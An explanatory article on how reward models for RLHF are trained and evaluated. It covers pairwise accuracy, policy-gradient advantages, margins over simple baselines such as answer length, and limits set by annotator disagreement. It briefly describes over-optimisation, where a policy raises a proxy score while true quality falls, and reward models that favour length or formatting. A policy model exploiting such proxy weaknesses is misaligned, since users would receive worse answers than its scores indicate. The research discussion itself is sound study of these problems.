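# How well learned reward models outperform simple baselines, and what weak reward signals do to policy optimisation

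## How reward models are trained, scored and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a single score, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. Developers train it on records of which of two answers people (or other AI systems) chose, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can say which of two answers they prefer. It became famous through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several stages in current language model training, alongside imitation of example answers and practice on problems with checkable solutions.

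The policy is the language model being trained. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible output, and training shifts probability from some outputs to others.

### From a human choice to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for a date the next day, when he and a girl will cycle to the beach. Summary A mentions the date and the beach and asks what to bring. Summary B adds that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous. A labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one, say B. The two summaries and the label form one preference pair, and the team released almost 65,000 of these pairs.

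On a subset of the comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the labelers agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time. This disagreement limits how well any model can predict a single person's choice.

To build the reward model, the team took a language model that could already summarise and added a small output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and output y. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

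P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeler prefers B. If the scores were equal, the chance would be 50%.

Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

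In the example, the labeler chose B, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the labeler chosen A, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction to the network's weights would have been larger. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, and a score of 1.2 means little by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

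The usual measure of a finished reward model is its pairwise accuracy: the share of preference pairs in which it gives the preferred output the higher score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it against a ground-truth reward g, meaning the real quality that the scores stand for:

accuracy = share of pairs (y, y′) for which sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(g(x, y) − g(x, y′))

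With human data, nobody observes g, and the label supplies the right-hand side. Coin-flipping gets 50%.

Two features of this definition cause problems later. It uses only the sign of the difference, so a gap of 0.8 and a gap of 0.001 count the same. The figure also depends on the set of pairs as much as on the model. One reward model that Razin and colleagues trained ranked 76% of pairs correctly on a standard preference dataset, but only 59% when the pairs came from the policy it would be used to train.

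### From scores to a better policy

With the reward model in hand, the developer returns to the language model. The training objective, averaged over prompts, is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, y is an output sampled from it, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For a single output, the KL penalty is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). If training has made summary B ten times as probable as it was under π_ref, then with β = 0.04 (a value that several experiments use) the penalty is 0.04 × 2.30, or about 0.09, and the score falls from 1.2 to 1.11.

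According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's scores deserve some trust. Lambert notes that many developers now switch the penalty off when they train models to reason on problems whose answers can be checked.

The objective uses the score r as a proxy reward and does not include human preferences directly. Optimising r raises the ground-truth reward only to the extent that r tracks it. Too much optimisation against an imperfect proxy can lower the ground-truth reward while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

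The standard way to climb this objective is policy gradient. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm compares the score with a baseline, roughly what the policy usually gets on that prompt. The difference is the advantage. A positive advantage leads to a small change in the weights that makes the answer more probable, and a negative one to a change that makes it less probable. In symbols:

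change in weights ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that raises the probability of y. Subtracting a baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. Because the procedure provides no reference answer to copy, it can only raise or lower the probability of answers the policy already writes at least occasionally.

Three versions come up throughout the literature, and they differ mainly in the baseline.

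PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict future reward, and uses the prediction as the baseline. It also computes the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. The update stops once that ratio moves outside a set band around 1 in the desired direction. According to Lambert, many language-model runs take only one step per batch of samples, so this limit never applies.

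RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) drops the second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's baseline is the average score of the others.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also samples a group of answers, 64 per question in that project, and computes:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

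Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the beach post, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61.

| Summary | Score | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.82 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.82 | −0.67 |

Summary 1 becomes more probable, summaries 3 and 4 become less probable, and summary 2 contributes nothing, although its score is twice that of the bottom two. The exact values depend on conventions, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation would change 1.63 to 1.41.

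The division matters a good deal when the reward is weak. If every gap between the scores shrinks a hundredfold, giving 1.01, 1.00, 0.995 and 0.995, the RLOO advantages also shrink a hundredfold, but the GRPO advantages barely change. GRPO therefore treats a tiny difference in score, which may be pure error, like a large one. If all four scores are identical, every advantage is zero under both methods, and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

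### Best-of-n and verifiable rewards

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n, the policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Best-of-4 would return the first of the four summaries above. Each request takes n times as much generation as producing a single answer.

Best-of-n still shifts the distribution of outputs away from the original policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the size of this shift as KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from 0.64 at n = 4 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain in reward. Best-of-n uses only the order of the answers' scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal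 for it. Policy gradient also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and has no such guarantee.

Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check rather than a learned model. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a short program extracts the final answer from the output and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs unit tests. Most recent reasoning models got much of their skill from this kind of training, which usually drops the reward model but keeps the same policy-gradient methods.

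*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which these zeros and ones go directly into the GRPO formula. If one answer in four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If two are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. A correct answer is therefore reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare. Lambert describes a dispute about whether this is a bias to remove or a useful emphasis on hard problems. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation.

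### When a model stands in for human judges

Checking whether a policy has improved requires comparing its new outputs with its old ones, and human comparisons are expensive. Gao and colleagues needed many comparisons to trace small effects over whole training runs, so they replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. This let them optimise a policy against a small model and use the large one to measure the "true" reward at any point in training. Razin and colleagues also use a reward model as the ground truth, the publicly available ArmoRM.

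Other experiments use prompted language models as judges. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) evaluates its policies with the simulated annotators of *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a toolkit that queries commercial language models for preferences.

Using a large reward model in place of human labelers has limitations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want, such as when a labeler picks an answer that only appears to do the job. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, and the experiment cannot detect mistakes that the small and large models share. Their labels were also deterministic, with the higher-scoring output always marked as preferred. This removes the disagreement found among human labelers and the limit it places on achievable accuracy.

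The simulated judges in *AlpacaFarm* agree well with human annotators and, like them, favour long answers and lists. But they also have biases that the humans lack, and the best training settings differ between simulated and human feedback. Singhal and colleagues, who study answer length, treat their own win rates with caution for this reason. Simulated ground truth is good evidence about mechanisms, such as whether a score can rise while quality falls, but weaker evidence about how large the effect would be with real people.

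### Two different questions

A reward model can be judged by whether it predicts preferences better than a simple baseline or by whether training on its scores gives a better policy, and the two are easily confused. A simple baseline is a rule that needs no preference training, such as always picking the longer answer (the length heuristic). The first test measures pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of pairs and reports the margin, which is the reward model's accuracy minus that of the best simple baseline on the same pairs. The second test requires a full training run and a judgment of the results.

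Singhal and colleagues report a case where higher reward model accuracy did not come with a larger policy improvement. Their reward model was 61.5% accurate on WebGPT, a set of human-labelled answers to open-ended questions, and 70% accurate on a set of technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, where user votes supply the labels. On both, the policy after PPO beat its starting point in 58% of simulated comparisons. The tasks differ in several other ways, so this is weak evidence on its own, but Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly even when its reward model is perfectly accurate.

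Even the easier question, about prediction, can only be answered by comparison. An accuracy of 61.5% is 11.5 points better than random guessing, but whether that is impressive depends on how a trivial rule would score on the same pairs.

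## Simple baselines for predicting preferences, and how far reward models beat them

On those same WebGPT pairs, Singhal and colleagues report that always picking the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time. The reward model beats that rule by 5.8 points, compared with 11.5 points over chance. Each simple baseline corresponds to one simple explanation of a reward model's accuracy, and we can't rule out that explanation until the reward model beats the baseline.

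### What each baseline rules out

Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two outputs and 25% of the time with four. Higher accuracy shows only that the scores have some connection with the labels.

The length heuristic picks summary B of the beach post because it has 28 words and summary A has 25. Over a whole dataset, its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred output is the longer one. That share was 58% in the data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). A reward model with only that accuracy may have learned little more than that people prefer longer answers.

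Copying can serve as a baseline when there is a source text, as in summarisation. Stiennon and colleagues measured it by finding the longest sequence of two-word phrases that appears in the same order, possibly with gaps, in both the summary and the original post. They then divided the sequence's length by the number of two-word phrases in the summary. Summary B would score well because it takes "my first ever date tomorrow" and "would like some tips" straight from the post. Beating this baseline shows that the reward model does more than favour the post's wording.

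ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries, measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the new one. The reference for the beach post has 21 words, and summaries A and B each contain 11 of them, so they tie on the single-word version of ROUGE. B's "nervous" is similar in meaning to the reference's "terrified", but ROUGE counts only matching words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the output's word sequences, from one to four words long, appear in the reference, and it penalises outputs that are too short. Both scores need a reference answer and a reward model does not, so a reward model can be useful even when it only ties with them. But a tie would suggest that resemblance to one good answer predicts people's choices as well as what the reward model learned from the labels.

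Log probability measures how likely a language model is to write a given text. If that model has not been trained on human feedback, a reward model that beats this baseline has learned something from the preference labels beyond what typical text looks like.

A prompt-blind classifier is trained on preference labels with the prompts removed. It can combine length, headings, tone and anything else in the responses. The idea comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, where researchers found that classifiers given only the second sentence did much better than chance. If a reward model cannot beat a prompt-blind classifier, its accuracy is no evidence that it measures whether an answer fits the question. A linear model on a few measured features, such as length and the number of list items, is a weaker baseline of the same kind.

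The baseline that takes the most compute is a general language model instructed to choose the better response. *IPO* (2025) describes a version in which the model gets the prompt and both responses, with the responses in random order because language models tend to favour whichever comes first. This baseline isn't entirely free of preference training, since developers also train commercial chat models on preferences, though not on the particular labels that the reward model learned from.

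### Summaries in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues ran most of these comparisons on summaries from their own policies. Both summaries in each pair came from the same policy, so a metric could not score well just by detecting which policy was better. The paper's supplement has the full matrix of agreement rates. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each predictor agreed with a labeler, for supervised policies (which learned by imitating human-written summaries) and for the policy trained on human feedback.

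| Predictor | Reddit, 1.3B supervised | Reddit, 6.7B supervised | Reddit, 6.7B feedback-trained | News, 6.7B supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 62.4 |
| Copying | 58.0 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 49.6 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| Log probability (6.7B model) | 61.9 | 54.3 | 47.3 | 47.6 |
| Reward model (6.7B) | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| Margin over best baseline | 8.9 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 4.1 |

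ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised policies, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from the feedback-trained policy, where the reward model still reached 62%. A likely reason is that labelers already preferred the feedback-trained policy's summaries to the human-written references, so resemblance to a reference was no longer a sign of quality.

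Length held up better than the other rules. It stayed near 56% on the feedback-trained policy while the others fell towards or below chance, and on news articles it reached 62.4%, only 4.1 points behind a reward model trained only on Reddit posts. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% as the smaller reward model's accuracy on news, but the matrix lists 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length, so the figure in the text probably comes from the wrong cell.) The 6.5-point and 4.1-point margins are each only about twice their standard error, assuming independent errors.

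Log probability tends to pick the shorter summary, presumably because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. On Reddit, it agreed with the length heuristic in only about 26% to 30% of pairs. This tendency would explain why it did worse than chance on news, where labelers leaned towards longer summaries.

The reward model beats every baseline in every column, but its lead over the best one varies threefold. The best baseline also differs between sets of pairs, so a comparison with ROUGE alone would have overstated the reward model's lead over the strongest baseline on three of the four sets.

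### Answers to questions, and chat

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and reported the length heuristic's accuracy on each.

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Reward model | Length heuristic | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 61.5% | 55.7% | 5.8 |
| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange answers | 70% | 59.6% | 10.4 |
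| RLCD | Prompts that asked a model for better or worse outputs | 80% | 63.1% | 16.9 |

Reward models beat the baselines by the smallest margin where people deliberately compared two answers, and by the largest where no person chose. In RLCD, a set of assistant conversations, the losing response comes from a model given an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful, so the reward model only has to detect the effects of that instruction. Dataset size may also matter, since WebGPT has 19,600 pairs and RLCD has 40,000, compared with the 100,000 used from Stack.

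The team also discarded training pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one. The reward model for WebGPT then got 52.6%, below the length heuristic and little better than chance, while the one for RLCD still got 73.1%. Balancing also reduces the amount of training data, so the drop on WebGPT can't all be attributed to length.

These were small models by later standards. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two stronger reward models from the openly available Skywork series, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a question to two language models and vote for the better reply. On 889 prompts, the length heuristic matched the voters' choice 65.1% of the time, the smaller reward model 76.7% and the larger one 77.6%. The reward models therefore beat length by 11.6 and 12.5 points, twice the margin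 Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT.

The team also tested BLEU, using reference answers written by other language models because Chatbot Arena has none. With five references per prompt, BLEU matched the voters' preferences 74.2% of the time, which cuts the larger reward model's margin to 3.4 points. (The paper's introduction gives that model 75.6% instead of 77.6%, which would make the margin 1.4 points.) With 889 prompts, each agreement rate has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so BLEU and the larger reward model perform similarly.

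BLEU's agreement with preferences depends on which model writes the references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement exceeded 72%, but with references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, it fell to 60.9%, below the length heuristic. In one example, the user asks for the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English. The reference contains the figure 6.1 billion and a heading for each language, and BLEU rewards the response that matches those. BLEU only matches words, but a strong language model supplies the knowledge in the reference. BLEU with strong references is therefore more comparable to the general-model baseline than to the length heuristic, and a reward model that barely beats it may still be much better than a trivial rule. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where two correct answers can look quite different. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's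 score predicted votes better than either alone, so the two make some different mistakes.

### Testing for use of the prompt

Both outputs in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so a scorer without access to the prompt could still get many pairs right. The simplest way to test this is to delete the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) did this with reward models used to pick the best of n solutions to mathematics problems. Removing the question changed the results only slightly. Replacing it with a question from a different problem harmed the results far more, and in one set of runs the average fell to 24.0, below the paper's baseline of 24.8.

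*Poolwise* (2026) appears to contradict this. It had reward models score the same response paired with its original prompt and with several other prompts. The original prompt scored highest in 94% to 97% of cases. When a fixed reply replaced the real response, the original prompt beat random alternatives in only 19% to 21% of cases, which is chance level with five prompts. So the reward models were matching the response to the prompt rather than just favouring some prompts.

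The two findings are compatible. A reward model can be very good at detecting that an answer belongs to a different question and still make little use of the question when ranking two answers that both belong. Swapping the question changes the scores because it creates a mismatch, while deleting it creates none and barely changes the ranking. Ordinary preference pairs are much more like the deletion case, since both responses are usually on topic. However, the mathematics result may not carry over to open-ended chat, because a worked solution tends to restate its problem, so the question adds less information.

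*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* extracted features from the text of responses that can be described in plain language, such as a multi-paragraph response with headers, and selected those that predict which response people chose. Across six widely used datasets, five to ten such features accounted for much of the preference signal. A later version of the work, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extended the analysis to seven datasets with a similar result. Since the features describe responses, the method is close to a linear baseline that ignores the prompt, and the results suggest that such a baseline would be hard to beat by a wide margin on those datasets.

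Reward models do not necessarily learn from the text everything that simple features capture. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a text-only model had a pairwise accuracy of 72%, and adding simple hand-built features improved it. Length and signs of refusal contributed less than the other features.

Linear baselines are much less accurate when both responses come from the same model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates people's ratings of AI responses to measurable features, including length, relevance to the prompt, coherence and refusal language. Length had the strongest association with ratings. Weights estimated from the first turn of each conversation correctly predicted 54.8% of choices in later turns, where people rated two samples from the same model (17,908 pairs, standard error 0.4 points). This is clearly above chance, but about ten points below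 the accuracy of length alone on Chatbot Arena.

The difference probably comes from which responses are paired. Chatbot Arena compares responses from different models, and these models have different styles, such as long answers with headings or short, plain ones. A rule that detects the more popular model's style will predict many votes. Policy training compares samples from the same model, which share most of their style, and Razin and colleagues found that reward models lose accuracy on these pairs too. We therefore can't assume that a 12-point margin on Chatbot Arena holds for the samples a policy produces during training.

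### Benchmark scores

Developers mostly compare reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI, measures pairwise accuracy on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In its specially built pairs, one answer is better for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other.

By 2025, the best reward models had little room left to improve on the original RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. Each prompt usually comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. Scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for other developers' models than for the team's own, a hint that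 some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

Part of the drop comes from the format. Suppose a reward model picks the good response out of four 84.6% of the time. On the other 15.4% of prompts, it ranks one to three bad responses above the good one. Its pairwise accuracy on the same responses is therefore between 84.6% and 94.9%.

The highest score in the paper is 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters. The best general-purpose language model used as a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5%. These scores are averages across six domains, and results differ widely between domains.

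| Domain | What makes a response wrong | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contains factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | +9.1 |
| Precise instruction following | Breaks a stated constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 | +4.4 |
| Math | Reaches a wrong answer | 77.6 | 89.8 | −12.2 |
| Safety | Complies or refuses when it should not | 96.7 | 88.1 | +8.6 |
| Focus | Answers a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 | +17.9 |
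| Ties | Is not among several valid answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | +0.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | +4.6 |

(In Ties, a reward model must also keep the gaps between equally valid answers smaller than the gap between valid and invalid ones, so 25% is not the chance score there.)

The trained reward model gets most of its lead from Focus. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a tool that searches text datasets for superficial features that predict the labels, found many in that domain. In principle, rejected responses there should be hard to identify without the prompt, since a response to a slightly different question may be excellent in itself. Length and formatting dominated, and nine of the ten features that most strongly predicted rejection concerned structure rather than particular words. The search involved no reward model, so it cannot show that Skywork-Reward-V2 relies on these cues, but their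 presence makes the model's 98.4% score in Focus weak evidence that it checks responses closely against the prompt. Ties also proved sensitive to length. In precise instruction following, where Skywork-Reward-V2 has its lowest score, none of the 95 candidate features tested held up.

Malik and colleagues compare their main results with only one trivial baseline, chance. They include no length or formatting rule and no prompt-blind classifier, so readers can't compute the margin over the best simple baseline from the published scores. The general models in the table are a strong baseline, and preference-trained models beat them by 4.6 points on average. But those general models date from 2025, and the ones available in late 2026 are several generations newer. Because the preference-trained models already trailed by twelve points in mathematics, the overall order may well have reversed.

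One half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from 2024, consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other half pairs correct with incorrect responses to existing test questions in science, mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on PPE and found that the scores fell in a range comparable to those on *RewardBench 2*. The correlation with *RewardBench 2* was 0.95 for the correctness half and 0.89 for the human votes. The same reward models therefore tend to do well on all of these tests, but the correlations don't show how far any of them would beat a length rule on the votes.

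Newer benchmarks build the control into their pairs. For *RMGAP* (2026), a language model takes several responses and writes a new prompt for each, making that response the natural choice without naming its style. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the responses the same way every time, so it could be right about only one prompt in each set. This should hold any prompt-blind baseline to chance, which is neater than measuring the baseline afterwards. RM-Bench instead varies the style of right and wrong answers, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a reward model that falls from 87.6% on the benchmark's easy pairs to 42.0% on its hard ones.

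### Constructed pairs and natural ones

One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, appears in both Malik and colleagues' results and Chang and colleagues'. It scored 75.3% on *RewardBench 2*, which is 50 points above chance. On the Chatbot Arena votes it scored 77.6%, which is 28 points above chance and 12.5 points above the length heuristic.

The accuracy of the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues varied widely with the pairs of summaries it compared. With titles used as summaries, it scored a post's real title above the title of a random post 98.5% of the time. It scored original summaries above copies in which the people had swapped roles about 97% of the time. It matched labelers' choices on 69.7% of ordinary pairs from the supervised policy of the same size, and on 62.3% of pairs from the feedback-trained policy.

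Some of this follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the true gap in quality between two outputs is 4 units, a labeler will choose the better one with probability σ(4), or 98%. With the beach example's gap of 0.8, the probability is only 69%, so even a scorer that knew the true quality of every output would disagree with almost a third of the labels. People who construct pairs aim for clear gaps and often remove doubtful cases. *RewardBench 2*, for instance, keeps a response in its factuality domain only if two language models agree on whether it is accurate. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, counts a vote no matter how close the two replies were in quality.

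The way pairs are constructed can also leave traces unrelated to the intended difference, as in Focus and probably in RLCD. A trivial rule may then do better on constructed pairs than on natural ones. The length heuristic got 63.1% on RLCD and 55.7% on WebGPT, and the reward model also did better on RLCD.

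## What a small margin over a baseline implies

On WebGPT, the reward model beat the length heuristic by 5.8 points. This small margin alone doesn't show that the reward model is unreliable, though it may well be. People disagree about which answer is better, which shrinks every margin, including that of a good reward model. A reward model can also do reasonably well on average and still fail on most of the pairs where the baseline fails.

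### How much accuracy the labels allow

Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons between Reddit summaries. On news summaries, their labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time and the larger reward model matched the labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, so the model appears to have almost reached the limit set by labeler agreement.

But an agreement rate is not the accuracy ceiling. It suffers from the mistakes of two people, whereas a perfect reward model would lose points only to the mistakes of one. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that each labeler independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

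agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 73% implies a labeler error rate, e, of about 16%. A perfect scorer matches a labeler whenever the labeler is right, so the ceiling on agreement with labelers is 1 − e, or 84%. For the news summaries, e is about 21% and the ceiling is 79%.

The same reasoning corrects a measured accuracy. A scorer whose true accuracy is a matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

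measured = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, so a = (measured − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e at 16%, the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT rises from a measured 61.5% to about 67%, and the length heuristic's rises from 55.7% to about 58%, so the margin grows from 5.8 points to about 8.5. This only illustrates the size of the correction, because the agreement rate used comes from summaries. On the news summaries, where the accuracies and the agreement rate come from the same task, the reward model rises from 66.5% to 78% and the length heuristic from 62.4% to 71%, so the margin grows from 4.1 points to 7.

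The distinction also explains how a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. On summaries from the smaller supervised policy, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model matched a labeler 70.8% of the time, while two labelers matched each other 68.6% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, and a language model matched their majority vote 72.0% of the time. A majority vote contains fewer errors than a single label, so a model can match it more often.

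The calculation's weak point is its assumption that every pair is equally hard. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) examines pairs from the same Reddit dataset, each labelled by many people. Annotators split 11 to 11 on a pair about planning a road trip, while all 22 agreed on a pair about dating a married man.

Take the extreme case, in which people are unanimous about some pairs and toss a coin on the rest. An agreement rate of 73% would then mean 46% unanimous pairs and 54% coin tosses, and no scorer could get more than 73%. In general, the ceiling lies somewhere between these two values:

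agreement ≤ ceiling ≤ ½ + ½√(2 × agreement − 1)

An agreement rate of 73% is consistent with an accuracy ceiling anywhere from 73% to 84%. A small margin over the baseline is more impressive when the ceiling is lower. If 54% of the WebGPT pairs had been labelled at random, the reward model would have been right on 75% of the rest and the length heuristic on 62%.

For the Reddit data, one result points towards the upper end. On pairs with enough labels, the majority of three labelers matched researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. If error rates were equal on every pair, agreement would rise to about 78%, and under the coin-toss picture it would not rise. However, the simple model does not fit everything, because it implies that the agreement rate between labelers and researchers should fall between the rates within each group, and the actual rate of 77% is higher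 than both. Sampling error may account for part of that difference.

The ceiling also falls as the outputs become more alike. Researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised policy's sample with a human-written reference, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two samples from the same feedback-trained policy. The ceiling for two samples from the same policy is therefore between 65% and 77%. The reward model's 62.3% on these pairs is fairly good if the ceiling is near 65%, although it looks poor when compared with 100%.

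More recent datasets report different levels of agreement, partly because their makers filter the data differently. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a preference dataset with scores from about 1,000 annotators, measures agreement by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements most. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first and 0.706 after human reviewers checked the annotations. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports 0.890. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the HelpSteer2 samples that had been dropped for high disagreement and found a kappa of 0.389. Kappa doesn't convert directly into a ceiling on accuracy, but the spread shows how much filtering can raise that ceiling.

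Selecting pairs with high agreement raises the ceiling but can make the training data less informative. Gooding and Mansoor argue that pairs with near-total agreement tend to have an obvious quality gap and to teach a reward model only superficial things. In their experiment, which used 2,000 pairs to train each reward model, the model trained on a range of agreement levels had the highest accuracy, and the one trained on the most contested pairs had the lowest.

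*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences about AI-generated graphic designs, publishes an accuracy ceiling with the data. Five designers judged each pair. On average, 74.1% of them sided with the majority, compared with 69% if they had voted at random. Treating 3–2 votes as coin tosses and clearer votes as fully predictable gives a ceiling of 76.7%, and the paper treats any accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of leaked test data.

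### If disagreement is a matter of taste

The correction treats a minority label as a mistake, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues dispute. In two datasets with several annotators per pair, they found diverging preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs. After reading a sample, they concluded that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or a prompt that left the task open. For example, when a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, an annotator could reasonably prefer a 53-word response to a 356-word one.

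If they are right, the ceiling stays the same, because a reward model that gives each answer one score can't match people who want opposite things and does best by siding with the majority. But the corrected figure of 67% would then be the share of pairs on which the reward model sides with most people, rather than its accuracy about quality. More labels per pair would identify the majority view more reliably but wouldn't help the model match the minority. A reward model that also received information about the person asking could, in principle, exceed the ceiling.

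When annotators disagree about a pair of answers, a reward model could at least give the two nearly equal scores. The models in the study mostly did not, even when the team trained them on every individual label instead of the majority vote. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was the larger of the two models that reached about 77% on Chatbot Arena. On pairs where annotators agreed, it gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 76%.

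However, people often change their labels, even though their tastes should be fairly stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%), with 73.9% agreement where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough, since the standard error with 75 repeats is about 5 points, but differences in taste alone don't explain why people changed their preference in about a third of cases. Because of this inconsistency, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its own models only on the "much better" pairs.

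Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue more generally that a label can express a stable preference, one formed on the spot, or none at all. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, but object to treating it like an arbitrary answer or a choice that depends on which response came first. Repeating the question doesn't reveal every problem, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent but will still disagree with one who reads it as "supportive".

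Much of the disagreement between annotators is also about whether either response is better at all. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and hired outsiders compared the same 209 pairs and could call a tie. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie. If a dataset doesn't allow ties, the labels for many such pairs will be close to random.

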